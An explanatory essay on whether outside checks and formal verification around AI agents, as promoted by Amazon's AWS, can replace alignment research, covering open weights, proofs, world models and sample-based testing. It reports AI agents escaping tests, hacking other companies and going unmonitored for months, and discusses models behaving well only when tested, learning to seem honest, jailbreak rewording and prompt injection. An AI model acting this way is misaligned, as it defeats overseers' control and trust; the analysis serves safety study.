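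Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model* reports that Amazon assessed the model for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy, but gives no results. It adds that anyone who hosts Ergo themselves is responsible for securing it. The licence allows people to modify the model if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy, but someone planning an attack would presumably ignore that policy.

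Krishna and colleagues describe three layers of protection for Nova 2.0 Lite: trained refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring. Ergo has open weights, and a downloaded copy comes with only whatever safety training is in them, which its owner can try to remove by fine-tuning. When Nemesys found the radiological uplift in Lite, Amazon could strengthen its filters for every customer. If someone finds a similar problem in Ergo, Amazon can fix the version it hosts but can't recall copies already downloaded. Evaluation before release therefore matters much more for Ergo than it did for Nova, and so does Amazon's claim to train models that resist malicious fine-tuning.

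On the other hand, outsiders can now test the model without Amazon's filters, as METR had wanted to do with Premier. They need expensive hardware, at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, but a university or a safety institute could afford it and would not need Amazon's permission to publish its findings.

### Where the proofs come in

Amazon's proofs and its model evaluations are separate evidence. The framework mentions automated reasoning only in an appendix on the company's security practices. Amazon proves properties of its encryption, authorisation and network software, and rejects any code change that breaks a proof. This is somewhat relevant to AI safety because such software helps protect the weights of Amazon's closed models, and a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. It doesn't help with Ergo, whose weights are public. The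 appendix has a single sentence on generative AI, which mentions using automated reasoning against hallucinations.

None of this is evidence about what a model will do. A proof would need a formula for the property, and nobody knows how to write one for the CBRN threshold, which is a prediction about whether a person without training could build a weapon with the model's help. Even a much simpler property would be hard to prove, since a network the size of Ergo is far too large for today's solvers to analyse.

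Evaluators can therefore only test samples, which can miss the case that matters, as the four tests on the course folder did. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen may answer it when someone rewords it, and Premier's record with the 120 prompts suggests that finding a wording that works would take little effort. Experts can help decide which questions to ask, but they can't cover them all.

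The proofs don't have this weakness, but they establish different things. A Cedar rule on refunds applies equally to Nova, Ergo or another company's model, whether or not anyone has evaluated that model, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a question about viruses. A good result in the Nemesys study, in turn, would not show that the model can be trusted with refunds. In its service card for Nova 2 Lite, AWS advises customers to test the model on their own content for each intended use, which neither a proof nor an evaluation by Amazon can do for them.

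## Can checks outside the model take the place of alignment research?

Outside checks can take the place of alignment research for some purposes. If a company can define exactly which actions it wants to forbid, and every action passes through a check, it can enforce the ban without knowing what the model is trying to do. Honesty is harder to enforce this way because nobody has found an adequate formula for it, and a dishonest model can do a lot of harm through permitted actions. Alignment research works directly on such requirements, but it also offers no proof that a model meets them.

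### Amazon's case

Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, argued for outside controls in a blog post on 23 November 2026, just over a week before the Greenlight launch. The Hindustan Times reports that he wrote that trust comes from engineering systems so that outcomes "are controlled regardless of what's running inside them", not from promises about intentions.

Cloud computing already works this way. AWS rents computers to strangers, some of whom presumably run malicious software. It can't know their intentions, so it limits what their programs can reach. Garman wants companies to treat agents similarly, giving each one at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer.

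A spending limit works equally well against bad intentions and honest mistakes, such as when a forged invoice fools a well-meaning agent. A $500 limit would also carry over unchanged to a new model, while the new model's honesty would need fresh tests. TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) reports Garman's warning that models change too often for a company to count on today's behaviour lasting. Limits that carry over are especially useful to AWS, which sells access to other companies' models and doesn't control their training.

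Outside checks can also keep up with the volume of work. All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* (2026) argues that people need efficient ways to verify what AI systems produce. A program can check a million payments a day against a limit, which no team of reviewers could do.

Garman proposes using several safeguards together. He compares AI safety to a car, whose brakes, steering and suspension work together, with the emergency brake as a last resort. He also recommends stress-testing the controls and monitoring models continuously. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), AWS calls its layered strategy "Trust in Depth", and one layer gives every agent a verifiable identity. Another layer is Greenlight, which *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* (Furrier, 2026) describes as verifying "specific rules" for agents.

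The comparison with the cloud is limited, though. AWS undertakes to stop one customer's program from reading another customer's data, but not to ensure that a payroll program calculates wages correctly. The comparison with a car is limited in a similar way, because good brakes help only if the driver wants to stop. A company that gives work to an agent wants it to stay within set boundaries and also to do the work well.

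### Testing models and slowing down

Garman's post came after a public argument about whether AI companies should slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported a more measured approach. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta replied that each company should assess and control its own risks.

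The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards* reports that Amazon took a position between the two. A spokesperson said companies should release models when they are "ready and safe to use", after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards. Amazon did not call for a slowdown or commit to the measures other companies had discussed. It did mention "risks if that doesn't happen collectively", where "that" apparently refers to progress in AI. This could be an argument for coordination or a reason not to slow down alone.

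Amazon's executives have since emphasised different things. Stephen Schmidt, its chief security officer, told Observer that it was very important for the industry and Western countries "to not overly constrain model production". Garman accepts in his post that a company might have to halt production of new models even while others release theirs without proper testing. The two views are compatible if Amazon favours voluntary pauses by individual companies over a general slowdown.

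Amazon has a commercial interest here, because it sells computing power to AI companies and would probably earn less if they slowed down. It also expects agents to buy a lot of it. "We think about agents as the customers," Garman told Furrier. His argument may still be right, but Amazon's customers have good reason to want independent evidence.

Amazon's standard for releasing models is also hard to reconcile with the phrase "regardless of what's running inside". To decide whether a model is safe to release, Amazon has to find out what the model can do and how it behaves, as it tried to do with Nova, and a check on tool calls doesn't provide that information. In practice, Amazon doesn't treat outside controls as a complete substitute for studying the model.

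### What can a formula capture?

The table compares four requirements that a company might have.

| Requirement | What an outside check can do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer above $500 | Compare the amount in each request with 500 | A transfer of $400 to the wrong person |
| Only the right password opens an account | Prove that the login program obeys this rule for every possible password | A program that also sends passwords to a stranger |
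| Write code without a hidden flaw | Look for each kind of flaw that somebody has described | Kinds of flaw that nobody has described |
| Do not deceive the user | Compare separate claims with known facts or rules | True statements that mislead |

The limit on transfers is easy to formalise because the request contains all the information needed to check it. Deception is much harder to formalise. Suppose a customer asks an investment agent whether a fund is risky, and the agent replies that the fund has gained value in each of the last three years. The reply is true, but it omits that the fund lost 60% of its value in the year before those three.

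If deception means saying something false, the agent has done nothing wrong. A stricter rule could require it to mention every relevant fact, but then somebody would have to define "relevant" for every question a customer might ask. Requiring every fact, relevant or not, would bury the loss in hundreds of pages. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes a similar point about misinformation, which can consist of genuine photographs presented out of context.

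Under a definition closer to the ordinary meaning, the agent deceives the customer if it tries to make her believe something it takes to be false. To apply this definition, a solver would need information about the agent's beliefs and intentions. Neither appears in the text of the answer, and nobody can yet read them reliably from inside a large network. So a solver might be unable to use even an agreed definition of deception.

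Formal methods do better with code. A specification for a login program might state:

correct password → access

A program that also accepts the secret word "heron" satisfies this formula, which doesn't restrict what happens with a wrong password. Changing "if" to "if and only if" closes the gap:

correct password ↔ access

A proof of the new formula rules out every secret password, including ones that no tester would try. But the program might still send each password it receives to a stranger. AWS could forbid that, since its security team already checks whether services write credentials to their logs. Each added rule removes one kind of flaw, but showing that a program has no hidden flaw means ruling out every kind. A programmer who wanted to hide something would choose a kind that nobody was checking for.

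Where no formula is available, a company can have another language model judge the agent's output. Schmidt recommends this for important work and told Observer that many designs lack such a judge. Because the judge is also a language model, how far the company can trust it depends on its training. It may miss the same errors as the agent, particularly if both come from the same developer. This kind of outside check therefore still relies on alignment research, at least for the judge.

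### Harm within the rules

Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies from 40 approved suppliers, with a limit of $500 per order. The agent places every order with one supplier, which charges $400 for goods that another sells for $360. After 1,000 orders, the company has overpaid by $40,000, even though every order followed the rules.

The company could require the agent to choose the lowest price, but then the agent would have to buy the cheapest chair even if it wouldn't last a month. Each new rule removes some of the agent's judgement, and that judgement is the reason for using an agent. ITPro reports that in his launch keynote, Garman attributed agents' flexibility to the fact that "they're instructed with intentions and goals". A company that gives an agent a goal lets it choose how to pursue that goal, and a rule about permitted actions can't show whether the agent made that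 choice for the company's benefit.

The purchase records don't explain the agent's choice either. The agent might be bad at comparing prices, the supplier's website might contain a prompt injection, or training might have given the model a preference for familiar brands. These causes need different remedies, and the last one is a problem for alignment research.

Garman's description of AI models strengthens the case for alignment research. He compares them to water, which doesn't want to enter a basement but will get in through any crack in the foundation. TechRadar quotes him calling models "optimizers" that will go through any gap their boundaries leave. If he is right, the rules need to be nearly complete, and how complete depends on what the model is optimising for.

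Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's possible actions is harmful but permitted by mistake. An agent that chose at random would take one about once in 10,000 steps, but an agent that benefited from them could take one at every step. Fixing the rules is like sealing the crack in Garman's basement, while alignment research is like draining the ground outside so that less water presses against the wall.

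In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their training didn't stop them from attacking, which shows why outside limits matter, but the limits around the test didn't stop them either. The Straits Times reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped tests and hacked other companies, and that they went unnoticed for months at a time. Monitoring therefore can't always be relied on to detect escapes that the limits fail to prevent.

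Garman could fairly reply that the boundaries in such cases were badly engineered and that better ones would have held, and he may well be right about any particular case. But these were leading AI companies running their own tests, and an ordinary company deploying an agent will often have less expertise.

### Models beyond the check's reach

A check can protect only the systems that send their requests through it. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that AWS can restrict what an agent may access and record what it does. But large companies will also run agents on other clouds and inside other firms' software, and need to govern them all together. She doesn't think the industry has fully solved this problem.

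A company can't enforce outside checks on an open-weight model once others run it themselves. Someone who downloads Amazon's Ergo can connect it to any tool without using AgentCore Gateway, and the download doesn't include the rules that Amazon's customers write in Cedar. The model keeps its safety training, but the new owner can try to undo it, so neither approach offers much protection against a capable and determined criminal.

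Some harmful outputs don't involve a tool call. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the harm comes from the explanation. A company that hosts the model can filter its answers, but the filter has to recognise dangerous content in any wording, so its judgements are uncertain in the same way as other judgements about language.

### Proving something about the network itself

One way to avoid these problems would be to prove that the model itself behaves well. This would require defining a set of inputs and a property of the output, then showing that the model's output has that property for every input in the set.

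Researchers have mostly done this for small networks and simple properties. A common example is *local robustness* in image recognition. Suppose a network labels a picture x as a stop sign. The property is:

for every picture x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, label(x′) = label(x)

A proof would show that no tiny change to the image x can make the network classify the sign differently. It would cover only images very close to x, and it wouldn't show that the original label is correct.

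The difficulty of such proofs comes from a network's structure. Many networks combine ordinary arithmetic with switches that replace negative numbers with 0. A miniature network with one input, x, and two switches could be:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose someone wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 3. A quick method is to calculate the range of each part. Since h₁ is between 0 and 3 and h₂ is between 0 and 2, y must be between −2 and 3. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y never exceeds 1, because the method doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same x.

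An exact method considers the switches case by case. If x is at most 1, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is greater than 1, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1. So the property holds for every x in the range. But each extra switch can double the number of cases, so there are soon too many to check. Practical tools use quick estimates where those are good enough and elsewhere split the problem into cases.

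The unsigned overview *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, from Delegation Risk Framework, puts the limit of such methods at about a million neurons, and only in specialised cases. This figure is a rough guide at best. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and although parameters are not neurons, the difference in scale is enormous. Language models also contain operations that are harder to analyse than simple switches.

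Faster tools wouldn't be enough, because it is unclear what they should prove. "A small change" has a natural meaning for pixels, but adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Proofs about individual prompts would cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 fragments. A proof that the model never deceives anyone would still need a formula for deception, which doesn't exist yet.

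*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes extracting what a neural network has learned as ordinary code, then verifying that code instead of the network. It points out that a physicist could probably write a program for a rocket-steering method she had discovered, but not for the way she recognises her mother. Calculating a delivery route is probably similar to steering the rocket, while judging whether an answer will mislead a particular customer seems much more like recognising a face.

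In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software but doesn't think it can replace AI safety work. He argues that building only such software, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. So general models would presumably still exist, and somebody would still have to make them safe.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for using proofs in AI safety aims to cover a system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a proof or an upper limit on the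 probability of a violation.

A warehouse robot shows how the parts fit together. The specification is that the robot must never hit a person who is standing still. Its sensors detect people 2 metres away, and it takes 0.2 seconds to react. If it travels at speed v and slows down at rate a, its stopping distance is:

stopping distance = 0.2v + v² ÷ 2a

The robot is moving at 2 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 metres, so it stops in time. This holds for any route set by the neural network that steers it, provided that the emergency braking overrides the network. So far, the proof works as Garman would like.

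However, the world model assumes a dry floor. If a spill halves the robot's braking, it needs 2.4 metres to stop and hits the person. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling effects conservatively where feasible, which here means allowing for a wet floor even if the floor is usually dry. The original proof then fails, and the engineers have to cut the top speed by a tenth, to about 1.8 metres per second, at which the robot stops within 1.98 metres. The new proof covers spills, but it still doesn't cover someone who walks towards the robot.

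Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model detailed enough for the specification and the way people will use the system, not a complete one. AWS's method for agents has roughly the same parts, with a much smaller world model. To enforce a limit on single transfers, the model has to cover little more than the transfer request, but to guarantee that no passenger ends up stranded, it would have to cover seats, weather and other customers.

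Dickson doubts that anyone can build good enough world models for the threats that matter most. He starts from the point that a proof covers only a description of the world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, for internal faults, but the tool did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson reports that about half of Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

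Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that formal methods could limit the risk from machines that make DNA. Dickson replies that scientists would have to simulate a new virus's effects on a human body over years to predict whether it would harm people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection and compares what the proposal asks for to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

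A commenter on Dickson's article objects that he attacks a stronger claim than supporters of formal verification make. The commenter says they could prove that a machine will never make certain known pathogens, or that nobody can log in to it without the right credentials, and don't need to prove that any given DNA sequence is harmless.

This is a good reply, and it makes the proposal far more practical, because a program can compare a DNA sequence with a list without simulating anyone's body. But it also narrows the guarantee, since a machine that refuses everything on the list might still make a new virus that isn't on it. The narrower proof resembles the $500 limit, while preventing the threat that worries people most is closer to "do no harm".

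Dickson also seems to overstate how much certainty the proposal requires. He writes that most of its advocates want guarantees of zero failures, but the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows a limit on the probability of failure. Such a limit would suit the warehouse robot, because engineers could measure how often the floor is wet. It helps less with a new virus or a deceptive model, because nobody has comparable measurements from which to estimate the probability.

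Other defenders argue that the slow adoption of formal methods so far is weak evidence about their future use. AI systems are getting better at writing proofs and translating requirements into logic, and more capable attackers will increase the demand for both. Sceptics have also underestimated the field before. In 1979 three prominent computer scientists argued that proofs would never matter to programming as they do to mathematics, but AWS now routinely uses proofs for its access policies.

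Dickson expects AI to provide this help too late. He may be wrong about the proofs, since Byron Cook says language models have already made tools such as Lean vastly easier to use. But easier proofs mainly improve the verifier. People still have to decide what counts as harm, and the world model has to be accurate. *The Singapore Consensus* lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes some of the most promising kinds as "challenging to construct".

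### What alignment research can show

Alignment researchers can study deception without a formula for it. They can show a model thousands of examples, ask people which answers are misleading, and train the model to avoid those answers. They can also look inside the network for patterns that accompany dishonest answers. This lets them work on requirements that a solver can't check, but their evidence comes from samples.

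Suppose researchers put a model in 10,000 situations where it could gain by deceiving someone, and it never does. They can be 95% confident that its true rate of deception in such situations is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model faced a million such situations a day, it could still deceive up to 300 people a day. To lower that limit to one person a day, the researchers would need about three million tests without a failure.

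Even this assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. A model that recognised the tests could behave well only during them, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't expose it. METR wanted to rule out something similar with Nova Premier. Looking inside the network may help, but a detector that works on known kinds of deception might miss a new one.

Training can also go wrong. If people reward answers that seem honest, a model can learn to seem honest without being honest. OpenAI and Anthropic both do a lot of alignment research, and both have had models break into other companies' systems.

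For a rule like the $500 limit, an outside check is clearly better than testing the model. If every transfer passes through a working check, none can exceed $500, whereas a model that passed 10,000 tests could still break the limit up to 300 times in a million attempts. But no outside check offers a similar guarantee against misleading answers like the investment agent's, so evidence that a model misleads fewer than 3 customers in 10,000 would be valuable. A company whose agent gives financial advice and moves money needs both outside checks and this kind of evidence about the model.

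Someone other than the supplier also needs to test both the outside checks and the model's honesty. Van der Hout told Observer that customers of Amazon or any other large cloud provider should think about "independent assurance", particularly if one company supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls. To test the outside checks, an independent tester could look for ways around the gateway and ask the company's own staff whether the rules match what they meant. Testing the model's honesty would take more cooperation, because the tester would need to use the model without its filters and choose situations that its developer hadn't seen.
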